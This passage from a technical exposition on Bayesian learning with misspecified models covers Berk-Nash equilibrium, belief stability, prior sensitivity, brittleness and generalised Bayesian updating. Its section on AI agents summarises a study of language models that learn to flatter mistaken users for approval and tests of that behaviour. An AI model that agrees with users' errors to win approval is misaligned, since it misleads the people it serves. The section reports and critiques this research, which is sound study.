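All of these limits require people to exchange their probabilities, but often people see only each other's guesses. Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, ran two experiments in which people guessed which of two states was true, saw their neighbours' guesses and guessed again. Their model allows for both Bayesians and people who follow the majority of their neighbours' last guesses. Majority-following can preserve a disagreement that averaging would remove. Suppose two fully connected groups of three people are joined by a single link, and each person follows the majority among their own last guess and their neighbours'. If everyone in one group guesses A and everyone in the other guesses B, the two linked people each see one dissenting guess against three for their own side, so nobody ever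 changes their guess.

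## Learners whose actions determine their data

Nora's patients responded to the drug at the same rate whatever she believed about it, but many learners influence the data they see. A shop, for example, learns how customers react only to the prices it charges, and it chooses those prices based on what it already believes about customers. The resulting data change its beliefs, which can change its prices. If none of the learner's models is true, the model closest to the truth in KL divergence may differ from one action to another, so the KL minimiser can change when the learner's behaviour does.

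Suppose a learner takes each action a in a share σ(a) of periods. By the argument behind Berk's theorem for passive learners, the distance that matters for model θ is an average over actions:

K(θ, σ) = Σ σ(a) × D(true distribution under a || model θ's distribution under a)

An action that the learner never takes has weight zero, so a model can be badly wrong about it at no cost.

### Berk-Nash equilibrium

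Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, gave a name to the points where this process can come to rest. A mix of actions σ is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if some belief meets two conditions:

* Every action in the mix has the highest expected payoff under that belief.
* The belief gives probability only to models that minimise K(θ, σ).

A Nash equilibrium has the same first condition but requires correct beliefs. Esponda and Pouzo prove that under mild conditions at least one Berk-Nash equilibrium exists, and that if behaviour converges, it converges to one.

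In their main example, a seller can charge a price of 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so average revenue is 68 and 20, respectively. The seller believes that average sales are a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The true values, a = 42 and b = 4, are outside these ranges. Sales vary around their average with normal noise of variance 1, so the KL divergence at each price is half the squared gap between true and predicted average sales.

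| Seller's behaviour | Closest model | Predicted revenue at 2 | Predicted revenue at 10 | Price the seller then prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always charges 2 | a = 40, b = 3 | 68 | 100 | 10 |
| Always charges 10 | a = 2 + 10b, with b from 3.1 to 3.5 | 54 to 60 | 20 | 2 |
| Charges 10 one time in 36 | a = 40, b = 10/3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | either |

Each price produces data that make the other price look better, so neither is an equilibrium on its own. If the seller charges 10 in a small share s of periods, the closest model has a = 40 and

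b = (3 + 92s)/(1 + 24s)

The seller is willing to use both prices only if 2(a − 2b) = 10(a − 10b), which means a = 12b, or b = 10/3. Solving for s gives s = 1/36, and this is the only equilibrium.

In equilibrium the seller expects average sales of 33.3 and 6.7 at the two prices, when the true averages are 34 and 2. But the predicted revenue of 66.7 equals the seller's actual average revenue, (35 × 68 + 20)/36, so checking only total revenue would not reveal the model's error.

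The feedback can also make a mistake permanent. Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack studied overconfident workers, and Esponda and Pouzo give a simple version. Average output is (ability + effort) × θ, where θ is the return to effort. Suppose ability and θ are both 1, effort e costs e²/2, and a worker is certain that their ability is 2. The best effort equals the worker's estimate of θ. At an effort of 1, average output is 2, which the worker explains by θ = 2/3. The worker cuts effort to 2/3, sees an average output of 5/3, and concludes that θ = 5/8. Effort and the estimate of θ converge to about 0.618, where the average payoff is 1.43, down from 1.5 at an effort of 1. The KL divergence at that effort is zero because the worker predicts output perfectly, so more data will not correct the error.

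### Beliefs follow the running frequency of actions

A theorem about settled behaviour is of little use for the seller, whose price never settles. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, show that the running frequency of past actions, σ_t, is enough to predict beliefs. They prove that the difference between the learner's average of K(θ, σ_t) and the smallest K at σ_t goes to zero, whether or not σ_t converges. At any late date, the learner therefore puts nearly all belief on models that fit the data so far almost as well as the best one. That belief need not be on the best one, because the best model's advantage over its rivals may also be shrinking.

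After t periods, one more action changes the action frequencies by only about 1/t, so the frequencies move slowly towards whichever action is best under the current KL minimiser. When the seller has charged 10 in fewer than 1/36 of periods, 10 is the better price under the KL minimiser, so the share of periods at 10 rises. The share falls when it is above 1/36. It therefore converges to 1/36 with probability 1, although the seller never chooses at random and the price keeps changing forever, as Yaw Nyarko showed in 1991. The seller's belief also converges, to the model under which the two prices are equally good.

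This can take a long time. A seller who inherited 100 periods of records at a price of 10 would charge 2 for about 3,500 periods before the share of records at 10 fell to 1/36.

Esponda and colleagues also give examples in which even the frequencies never converge. Esponda and Pouzo report that Drew Fudenberg, Gleb Romanyuk and Strack showed that a learner who cares about the future may see a lasting benefit in experimenting, and so keep changing actions where a short-sighted learner would stop.

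### Why KL divergence does not settle stability

Learning can stop at an equilibrium, but a run of unusual data may still move learners away from it. Certainty of a model is locally stable if, for any probability below 1, learners who start close enough to that certainty converge to it with at least that probability. With finitely many models, this holds if the model is strictly closer in KL divergence than any other model to the distribution of data that a learner certain of it would generate.

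This test fails when confident learners stop collecting informative data. Suppose a worker's ability is either 0.2 or 0.4, and the worker can put in effort to make feedback more informative. With effort e, the feedback is good with probability 0.5 + e × ability, but the worker mistakenly thinks the constant is 0.49. As the worker becomes surer of their ability, effort seems less worthwhile, and a worker who is certain puts in none. Feedback then doesn't depend on ability, so both possible abilities fit it equally well, and certainty in either one is a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

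Certainty of the true ability is unstable, while certainty of the higher ability is stable. Suppose the true ability is 0.2, and the worker is nearly sure of this and makes an effort of 0.02. Good feedback arrives with probability 0.504, while the low-ability model predicts 0.494 and the high-ability model 0.498. The high-ability model's prediction is closer, so the data favour it even though it is false. With more than two possible abilities, the worker ends up certain of the highest one, whatever the truth and however small the error in the constant.

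Comparing KL divergences at nearby beliefs does not always correctly predict whether certainty of a model is stable. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2021), in *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning*, construct a case where one model is strictly closer to the truth at every nearby belief, yet certainty of that model is unstable. KL divergences determine only the average drift of the log odds. Near certainty, both this drift and the random variation around it can shrink to zero. If the drift shrinks much faster than the variation, chance fluctuations can carry the belief away from certainty.

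### The martingale approach

Frick and colleagues therefore compare models by a different average. Model θ q-dominates model θ′, for some number q > 0, if

average of [θ′(x)/θ(x)]^q under the true process ≤ 1

where θ(x) is the probability that model θ gives to observation x. If the condition holds, the odds of θ′ against θ, raised to the power q, never rise on average, so they form a supermartingale. They also never fall below zero, and a classical theorem says that a supermartingale with a floor converges with probability 1. The log odds have no floor, so this theorem does not apply to them.

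Nora's 20% model is closer to the truth in KL than her 1% model, but it does not dominate the 1% model with q = 1, because the likelihood ratio of the 1% model to the 20% model averages 1.12. With q = 1/4, the ratio raised to the power q averages 0.997, so the fourth root of the odds for the 1% model over the 20% model never rises on average. The chance that those odds ever reach 100 times their starting value is then at most 100^(−1/4), or 32%. The KL minimiser of a convex set of models dominates the others in the set with q = 1, which lowers this bound to 1%.

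At any single belief, q-dominance adds nothing to the KL ranking, because a model that is strictly closer in KL dominates its rival for some small enough q. But the stability theorem requires one q to work at every belief near certainty. When each observation changes the odds only slightly, q works if it is less than about twice the drift towards the model divided by the variance of the change in log odds. A single q therefore exists only if the drift does not become negligible compared with the variance, which the KL comparison does not show. In the feedback example, every q between 0 and 1 works, because both models underestimate the chance of good feedback and the high-ability model underestimates it by less.

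The average in the definition is closely related to Rényi divergence. If θ is the true process and q is below 1, it equals

exp(−(1 − q) × D_q(θ′||θ))

where D_q is the Rényi divergence of order q. When both models are wrong, the average involves three distributions. Frick and colleagues point out that ranking models by q-dominance is then not the same as ranking them by their Rényi divergences from the truth.

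KL divergence can also be used to find where beliefs end up from any starting point. A model is eliminated if some single other model has a smaller KL divergence from the true data distribution at every belief over the remaining models, and this step is repeated on the models that remain. If the data depend continuously on the learner's beliefs, belief concentrates on the models that survive. Suppose the overconfident worker initially allows any return to effort from 0 to 1. Effort must then lie between 0 and 1, and the closest models for such efforts have returns between 1/2 and 2/3. When effort is limited to that range, only returns between 0.6 and 0.625 survive, and further rounds shrink the range to a single value, about 0.618.

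### Beliefs that never settle

The learners discussed so far choose the action that looks best under their whole posterior. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, study Thompson sampling, a rule common in online experiments. Each period, the learner draws one model at random from the posterior and acts as if it were true.

Suppose a doctor has two drugs and two models. Under model 1, drug 1 has an average benefit of 1 and drug 2 has none, and under model 2 it is the other way round. Results vary with normal noise of variance 1. Dai and colleagues prove that when two models recommend different actions, there are three possible patterns, and the true benefits determine which one occurs:

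| True benefit of drug 1 | True benefit of drug 2 | Results from drug 1 favour | Results from drug 2 favour | Doctor's belief in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | model 1 | model 2 | certain of one model, depending on luck and the prior |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | model 1 | model 1 | certain of model 1 |
| 0 | 0 | model 2 | model 1 | fluctuates forever |

When both drugs work, two doctors with the same prior and the same models can become certain of opposite models, so the total variation distance between their beliefs goes to 1. They differ only in which patients they happened to treat with which drug. If they had shared all their records, their posteriors would have been identical at every date. A mistaken belief can also lead to worse treatment. If drug 2's true benefit were 0.6, its results would still favour model 2, and a doctor who settled on drug 2 would give every later patient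 0.4 less benefit than drug 1 would.

When neither drug works, each model loses support whenever the doctor acts on it. The belief keeps changing, but its probability distribution converges over time. The share of patients who receive each drug also converges, and it must make the two models' average KL divergences equal, because otherwise the log odds would drift. If drug 1's true benefit were 0.2 and drug 2's were 0, drug 1 would go to 62.5% of patients, regardless of how many the doctor had already treated. Dai and colleagues extend the analysis to larger sets of models. They find that, if the models are wrong in roughly symmetrical ways, the conditions for every model to keep some belief forever become harder to meet as the number of models grows.

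A different problem arises when several explanations make the same predictions, as they did for Jin's worker, who came to blame a poor career on her ability and not on her circumstances. Suppose she can pay a yearly fee to stay on a waiting list for a better job, which is worthwhile only if she has ability. Paying forever could be a Berk-Nash equilibrium, since the belief that justifies it fits her data perfectly. Jin rules it out by allowing belief only in the tied explanations that Bayes' rule selects. Jin calls an equilibrium that meets this restriction a singular equilibrium, and every action that a learner settles on must be one.

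A singular equilibrium may not exist. Data from one action can lead Bayes' rule to select an explanation under which a second action is best, and data from the second action can lead it to select an explanation under which the first is best. Beliefs can then cycle even if one of the learner's parameter values is correct. Jin notes that this can happen only for a set of true values to which the prior gives probability zero, so the learner is certain in advance that it will not happen.

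### An application to AI agents

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses Berk-Nash reasoning to explain why chatbots flatter their users. In its model, a chatbot is rewarded for approval and either agrees with a mistaken user or gives an honest correction. It assumes that if agreeing wins approval with probability θ, honesty wins it with probability 1 − θ. Suppose the true rates are 60% for agreeing and 90% for honesty. A chatbot that always agrees learns that θ is 0.6, infers that honesty would succeed only 40% of the time, and keeps agreeing. Honesty is the only possible long-run outcome if its approval rate is above one half and the rate for agreeing is below one half. If both are above, either behaviour can last, and if both are below, the chatbot alternates. An agent that knew the true rates would be honest whenever honesty won approval more often. Xu and colleagues tested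 six families of language models, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, and report that the models' behaviour changed with the approval rates as the theory predicts. The thresholds at one half follow from the assumption that the two rates add up to 1. In the example above, a learner that estimated the rates separately and tried both answers often enough would choose honesty. The experiments count against agents that know the true rates, but they do not show that language models hold beliefs of this form. A simple habit of repeating whatever won approval and switching after a rejection would produce a broadly similar pattern.

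## Small differences in priors and models

Most people who use Bayes' rule expect their priors and models to be slightly wrong, because nobody can put an opinion into exact numbers. They need to know whether small errors in these inputs lead to only small errors in the conclusions. Evidence can magnify a difference, as the drug trial did for A and B, but it is less obvious whether the magnification has a limit and whether it grows with the amount of data.

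### The derivative of the posterior

Suppose an analyst uses a prior P but should have mixed in a small share ε of another distribution Q. Evidence x turns P and Q into posteriors P′ and Q′ and, as with any mixture, multiplies the share ε by about p_Q(x)/p_P(x). It therefore multiplies the total variation between the analyst's prior and the right one by about

[p_Q(x)/p_P(x)] × TV(P′, Q′)/TV(P, Q)

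This factor is the size of the posterior's derivative with respect to the prior, in the direction of Q. Diaconis and Freedman calculated this derivative and its maximum size in *Consistency of Bayes Estimates*. For a continuous prior, the factor is largest when Q puts all its probability on the best-fitting θ, and it then equals the likelihood of the evidence at that θ divided by the average likelihood under P.

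For Ivy, who spread her belief evenly over all biases of a coin, the largest factor is about 8 after 50 heads in 100 tosses and about 80 after 5,000 heads in 10,000. Gustafson and Wasserman (1995), in *Local Sensitivity Diagnostics for Bayesian Inference*, give a normal example. The prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and each of n readings has noise of variance 1. If the readings average x̄, the largest factor is

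√(n + 1) × exp(n x̄²/(2(n + 1)))

| Readings | Factor if they average 0 | Factor if they average 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 73 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 739 |

The square root appears because the likelihood concentrates on a range of θ about 1/√n wide, and the average likelihood shrinks with that range. With k parameters, the range narrows in k directions, so the factor grows like n^(k/2). For ten parameters, quadrupling the data makes the factor about a thousand times larger. The exponential measures how badly the data conflict with the prior.

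Gustafson and Wasserman prove that the factor grows at the same rate even if the analyst considers only priors whose density ratio to P stays within narrow limits. The growth therefore does not require a prior as extreme as Q, which puts all its probability on a single value.

Other f-divergences do no better. If two distributions are very close, every f-divergence with a smooth generator is nearly proportional to χ², so the choice of generator drops out. The factor for f-divergences is then

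(variance of Q(θ)/P(θ) under the posterior) / (variance of Q(θ)/P(θ) under the prior)

If Q differs from P only in a tiny region around the best-fitting value, the prior variance is tiny but the posterior variance is not. The worst case again grows like n^(k/2).

### Why two fixed priors can still converge

Taken literally, this means that conclusions depend more on the prior as data accumulate. The result is still consistent with the theorems on merging because the worst prior changes with the data.

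Suppose 100 readings in the normal example average 0, and an alternative prior doubles the original prior's density within 0.054 of zero, then rescales it to integrate to 1. With 10,000 readings that average 0, the region to double is ten times narrower, within 0.0054 of zero.

| Readings | Region of doubled density | Total variation between the priors | Total variation between the posteriors | Ratio |
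|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | within 0.054 of 0 | 0.040 | 0.172 | 4.3 |
| 10,000 | within 0.0054 of 0 | 0.0043 | 0.172 | 40 |

The ratio is larger in the second row only because the second pair of priors starts closer together; the posteriors are no further apart. Doubling the density gives a log-ratio range of log 2, so shared evidence can never make the total variation between such a pair exceed 0.172. If the readings continue under the first alternative prior and 10,000 of them average 0.03, the total variation between the posteriors falls from 0.172 to 0.004.

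Smith and Rigat (2011), in *Isoseparation and robustness in parametric Bayesian inference*, conclude that the total variation between two priors has almost no bearing on the total variation between their posteriors. They instead measure how much the log-ratio of the priors varies over a small region of θ. Evidence does not change this local range, whether or not the model is right. If both posteriors concentrate in a region where the log-ratio is nearly constant, they must be close.

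This helps when the log-ratio of the priors is unbounded, as with the two physicists' normal priors with variances 1 and 4. Between θ = 0.9 and θ = 1.1, that log-ratio varies by only 0.15. After 1,000 readings that average 1, both posteriors have nearly all their mass in that interval, so the total variation between them is at most about 0.04.

### Priors for which the factor shrinks

Gustafson and Wasserman looked for smaller classes of priors that would give analysts a diagnostic they could compute and trust. If the alternative priors are normal with the same variance as the analyst's prior, the factor for total variation shrinks like 1/√n. It is roughly the standard error of the estimate divided by the prior's standard deviation, times a term for conflict between prior and data.

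Allowing every normal prior brings the growth back if the analyst mixes linearly, because a small share of a very narrow normal distribution adds a spike. Geometric mixing of two normal distributions gives another normal distribution, so no spike can form. With geometric mixing and an f-divergence, the worst factor over all normal priors shrinks like 1/n in the normal example:

| Readings | Average 0 | Average 2 | Average 4 |
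|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.999 | 3.774 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.361 | 1.397 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.080 | 0.313 |

A factor above 1 is still a warning sign, as when five readings average four prior standard deviations from the prior mean. The same calculation shows which part of a prior matters. In an example with two correlated parameters, the posterior for the first is four times as sensitive to the prior on that parameter as to the prior on the second.

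These factors describe very small changes. An analyst with a range of plausible priors would rather know the largest change over that range, which usually means computing many posteriors. *A computationally-tractable measure of global sensitivity for sampling-based Bayesian inference* (Odnoblyudova, Dellaporta and Briol, 2026) avoids this by using the Fisher divergence, the average squared difference between the slopes of two log densities, which needs random draws from only one reference posterior. If only the prior changes, the likelihood cancels and the slopes of the log priors are enough. Under regularity conditions, the Fisher divergence also puts upper bounds on total variation, KL divergence and Wasserstein distance. However, it is not an f-divergence, and its value changes if the analyst expresses the parameter on another scale.

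### Brittleness

When two learners use the same likelihood, it cancels from the ratio of their posteriors, but a slight difference between their likelihoods remains in the ratio and can build up with each observation.

When there are few possible outcomes, small errors in the prior or model are usually harmless. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, describe a bag of 102 coins, one of which always lands heads while the rest are fair. If a coin drawn at random gives ten heads in ten tosses, the probability that it is the one that always lands heads is 0.910. Someone who thinks the bag holds 100 coins gets 0.912.

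"On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference" (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2015) reports that, for continuous quantities, two people with arbitrarily close models can draw opposite conclusions from the same data, however much data they have. Models count as close if they are close in total variation or agree on a finite list of averages. Any model and prior can also be adjusted slightly to give any desired conclusion.

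*Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) gives a simple example with a parameter θ between 0 and 1 and one reading at exactly 1/2. Model b is the same as model a, except that for θ below 0.999 it gives probability zero to a tiny interval around 1/2. If the instrument is precise enough to place the reading inside that interval, a learner with model b must conclude that θ is above 0.999. The learners' estimates of the quantity of interest, the average reading, are then close to 1 under model b and 1/2 under model a. The total variation between the models is proportional to the width of the interval, which can be as small as we like.

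Total variation limits differences between probabilities, but Bayes' rule uses ratios. Cutting a probability from one in a million to zero changes the first by almost nothing and the second without limit. A limit on ratios does give protection. If two models' log probabilities for one observation never differ by more than c, at any θ, then two learners with the same prior satisfy

TV after n observations ≤ tanh(nc/2)

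For c = 0.01 this gives 0.05 after ten observations and 0.46 after a hundred. After a thousand it is nearly 1, so it is no longer informative.

*Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, a reply from Los Alamos National Laboratory, accepts the theorem but denies that Bayesian inference breaks down, because the extreme models depend on the observed data. Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, agree that the models depend on the data, but answer that robust Bayesian analysis has always computed its worst cases after seeing the data. They describe brittleness as an extreme form of dilation. Evans, reviewing a companion paper, stresses that the result depends on the class of priors and the measure of robustness. Wasserman (2013), in *Wasserman on Wasserman*, considered the challenge still unanswered.

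The reply is convincing for someone who fixes a model in advance. If the interval has a probability of one in a million, a person who chose the interval beforehand would almost never see a reading inside it. Such a reading would also count heavily against model b. If the prior is even and every θ gives the interval the same probability under model a, the reading is a thousand times less probable under model b than under model a. The reply is less reassuring about someone who chooses a model after looking at the data, as many analysts do. They could reach a conclusion of their choice with a model that looks no different from anyone else's.

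### Two models that look the same

Learners' opinions can also separate under less contrived models. *On the Stability of General Bayesian Inference* (Jewson, Smith and Holmes, 2023) compares two common models for measurement errors, the normal distribution and the heavier-tailed Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom. When the normal is scaled to match the Student-t's quartiles, the total variation distance between them is at most 0.043, and their graphs are hard to tell apart by eye.

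In one simulation, 90% of 1,000 observations came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 10% came from one with mean 5 and standard deviation 3. Two learners had the same prior for the centre and scale, but one used a normal model and the other used a different model. After updating by Bayes' rule, their predictions differed greatly. The normal distribution that minimises the KL divergence has the same mean and variance as the data. Here its centre is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 2.0, which describes neither group of observations well.

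The tails cause the separation. At a centre of 0 and a scale of 1, an observation of 8 is about 370 million times as likely under the Student-t model as under the normal one, a difference of 19.7 in log likelihood. A learner with the normal model must widen the distribution or move its centre to accommodate such an observation. Jewson and colleagues' guarantee of stability under Bayes' rule requires the log probabilities of the two models to be close everywhere, including for events so rare that nobody has a reliable opinion about them.

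### Updating as an optimisation

Their remedy changes the updating rule. To see what there is to change, we can write Bayes' rule as the solution of a minimisation problem. Among all distributions q over θ, the posterior minimises

average of −log likelihood(θ) under q + D(q||prior)

The first term measures how badly q fits the data, and the second how far q has moved from the prior. Substituting Bayes' rule into the sum turns it into D(q||posterior) − log p(x), which is smallest when q is the posterior. For Ann after one head:

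| Ann's new belief | Misfit | KL from her prior | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her prior, unchanged | 0.938 | 0 | 0.938 |
| Certainty that the bias is 3/4 | 0.288 | 1.386 | 1.674 |
| The Bayesian posterior | 0.717 | 0.109 | 0.827 |

Pier Giovanni Bissiri, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker proposed in 2016 that a learner may replace −log likelihood with any loss, a number that says how badly θ does on the data. The minimiser is then

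new belief(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × exp(−w × total loss of θ)

where w sets the weight of the data against the prior. Jewson and colleagues call the method general Bayesian updating. It keeps one important feature of Bayes' rule, which is that updating on two batches of data in turn gives the same result as updating on both at once. Belief now gathers on the θ with the smallest average loss, which need not be the KL minimiser.

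Jewson and colleagues use the loss that belongs to the β-divergence, which is not an f-divergence. If f(y) is the density that a model gives to an observation y, the loss is

−f(y)^(β−1)/(β − 1) + (1/β) × integral of f^β

As β approaches 1, this becomes the log loss, up to a constant. For larger β, a very improbable observation adds only a limited amount to the loss, because f(y)^(β−1) goes to zero while log f(y) goes to minus infinity. With β = 1.22, the first term for the observation of 8 differs between the two models by 0.64 instead of 19.7. The two learners' predictions were then almost the same, and both followed the 90% of the data centred on 0.

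For models within ε of each other in total variation, they also bound the difference between the two learners' distances from the truth, measured by β-divergence. With β = 2, discrete outcomes and plenty of data, the bound is 2ε. It grows without limit as β approaches 1, the value that corresponds to Bayes' rule. The example with 1,000 observations shows that Bayes' rule can be unstable, but the comparison of bounds does not prove that it always is, because the conditions compared are only sufficient for stability.

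In one test they fitted mixtures of normal distributions to the velocities of 4,215 galaxies, adding components one at a time. Going from three components to four changed the predictions by 0.12 in total variation under Bayes' rule and by 0.04 with β = 1.5. Going from two to three changed them by 0.27 and 0.22, so predictions under the new rule still respond to a change that matters.

The loss can also be an f-divergence. Thomas, Pesonen and Corander (2020), in *Generalised Bayes Updates with f-Divergences through Probabilistic Classifiers*, multiply the prior by exp(−n × D_f), where D_f is the divergence between a model and the distribution of the data. They estimate D_f by training a classifier to distinguish real observations from simulated ones. They report advice to use total variation when outliers are a concern, and KL divergence when the tails matter or there is little data.

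The choice of loss could change how Nora treats her patients. Her 1% model was closer to the truth than her 20% model in total variation, but not in KL divergence. If she used total variation as her loss and one patient in ten responded, then after 1,000 patients she would favour 1% by about 22,000 to 1. She would then stop giving the drug because too few patients respond to it.

Two people who share a loss and a weight w still multiply their priors by the same factor, so their log-ratio range stays fixed and the limit tanh(h/4) still holds. However, A may now expect D(A||B) to grow, because the earlier result that ruled this out requires the factors to be probabilities that both people assign to the evidence, and exp(−loss) generally is not a probability.

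### Tempering

The simplest change, which statisticians call tempering, is to keep the log loss and set w below 1, which raises the likelihood to the power w. Each observation then counts as a fraction of one, which also fixed the regression that did not settle. With w = 1/2, Nora's belief in the 20% model after 100 patients would be 99.5% instead of 99.998%, as if she had seen 50. Her belief would still concentrate on the same model, but more slowly.

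People who temper differently can disagree after the same evidence. Suppose two doctors both give a drug a 10% chance of working, and a trial result is 30 times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't. The doctor who uses w = 1 moves to 77%, and the one who uses w = 1/2 moves to 38%. Their opinions converge again if further evidence keeps favouring the same hypothesis.

Tempering a whole posterior, prior included, describes learners who gradually forget. Smith and Rigat point out that raising two densities to the power a multiplies their log-ratio range by a. If A and B raise their beliefs to the power 0.9 each month, their log-ratio range falls from 2.398 to 0.84 after ten months, and their total variation is then at most 0.21, whatever they observe in the meantime.

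### A different penalty for leaving the prior

The second term of the minimisation can change too. A KL penalty is infinite for any belief that gives weight to something the prior rules out, such as Dana's fair coin. Mildner, Giampouras and Damoulas (2025), in *Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors Under Prior Misspecification*, replace the KL penalty with a bounded divergence, such as total variation. The penalty for abandoning the prior is then finite, and the misfit of a bad model eventually exceeds it. They prove that belief concentrates on the θ with the smallest loss at a rate just slower than 1/n for any prior, even one that excludes the best θ.

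Suppose Dana adopts this rule with total variation as the penalty and considers biases of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, though her prior still gives 1/2 no weight. After 52 heads in 100 tosses, the log likelihood of a fair coin is 12 higher than that of 3/4 and 17 higher than that of 1/4. The penalty for moving all her belief to the fair coin is only 1, so she moves it. Under Bayes' rule she would be almost 99% sure of 3/4.

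Dana's conclusion now depends on how she divides the tosses into batches. If she updates after every single toss, a head moves all her belief to 3/4, because 3/4 fits a head better than 1/4 does by log 3, or 1.10, which is more than the penalty. A tail moves it all back. She never reaches the fair coin, although she sees the same 100 tosses. The rule also overrides a prior that excluded something for good reasons.

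### Information without a likelihood

Sometimes a learner receives a statement about probabilities, such as a panel's report that one outcome is twice as likely as another, but has no model of how the statement arose. Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Inertial Updating with General Information*, treat such a statement as a set of permitted distributions. The learner moves to the closest permitted distribution, as Ann did when she learned that the bias was not 3/4. The paper calls this inertial updating. It also shows that treating the statement as an ordinary signal would rule out very little, since almost any response is Bayesian under some choice of likelihoods.

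The rule of moving to the closest belief that fits new information has been axiomatized. Minimizing an f-divergence gives Bayes' rule when a learner rules something out. Under mild technical conditions, the f-divergences are also the distances that extend Bayes' rule to statements of the form "event E has probability β". Learners with the same prior who use f-divergences with strictly convex generators reach the same posterior from these statements, and from statements that E's probability lies in an interval. For example, if Ann learns that the chance of a 3/4 bias is at least 60%, she raises it from 25% to 60% and splits the remaining 40% between the other two biases in their old proportion.

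People who share a prior can disagree after receiving other kinds of information. Suppose several people assign probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to three outcomes, then learn that the first two are equally likely.

| Distance minimised | First outcome | Second outcome | Third outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| D(prior\|\|new belief) | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.394 | 0.394 | 0.211 |
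| D(new belief\|\|prior) | 0.388 | 0.388 | 0.224 |

Only the first distance leaves the third outcome's probability unchanged, and Dominiak and colleagues use a stronger version of this property to single out that direction of KL divergence. They prove that, with at least four outcomes, any two different f-divergences with smooth generators lead to different beliefs for some piece of information. Two people who have the same prior and public information, and who update the same way on ordinary events, can therefore disagree and both expect to gain by betting against each other. Aumann's agreement theorem does not apply, because it assumes that both people condition on events.

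The gaps in this table are small, at most 0.024 in total variation. They can matter more when the information offers a choice between separate possibilities. In one of the paper's examples, two policymakers share the prior (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), and scientists report that the truth is either (0.3, 0.375, 0.325) or (0.335, 0.405, 0.26). One policymaker minimises D(prior||new belief), which is 0.0241 for the first candidate and 0.0238 for the second, and so adopts the second. The other minimises squared Hellinger distance, which is 0.0119 for the first candidate and 0.0122 for the second, and so adopts the first.

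All f-divergences rank two candidate beliefs the same way exactly when a random process that leaves the prior unchanged can turn one candidate into the other. The data-processing inequality proves one direction of this result, since such a process cannot move a candidate further from the prior. The choice of divergence also stops mattering when the learner knows how the information arose, because Bayes' rule then determines the answer. When the origin is unknown, some evidence suggests that people behave roughly as the theory describes. Dominiak and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which people received recommendations from an opaque source. A version of the theory's rule in which people move only part of the way from the prior explained 91% of the predictable variation in their answers, compared with 42% for a generalised form of Bayes' rule.

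### The cost when the model is right

If the model is correct, every loss other than the log loss wastes some of the information in the data. For the mean of normal data with known variance, using the β-divergence multiplies the large-sample variance of the estimate by (β²/(2β − 1))^(3/2) compared with the log loss.

| β | Extra data needed to match Bayes' rule |
|---|---|
| 1 (Bayes' rule) | none |
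| 1.22 | 5% |
| 1.5 | 19% |
| 2 | 54% |

A learner who starts from a flat prior and tempers with w = 1/2 gets the same estimate as under Bayes' rule, but reports twice the variance that the data justify and needs twice as many observations to become equally sure.

For the two learners with the normal and Student-t models, nearly identical predictions are well worth the 5% more data they require. More protection requires more data, and Jewson and colleagues note that maximal stability would mean never updating the prior. They suggest choosing β based on how far wrong the model's probabilities could plausibly be. For discrete outcomes, β = 2 suits someone willing to let an error of ε in the model become an error of at most 2ε in the conclusions. In the normal case it requires about 50% more data, so an analyst with good reason to trust the tails of the model should stay closer to Bayes' rule.
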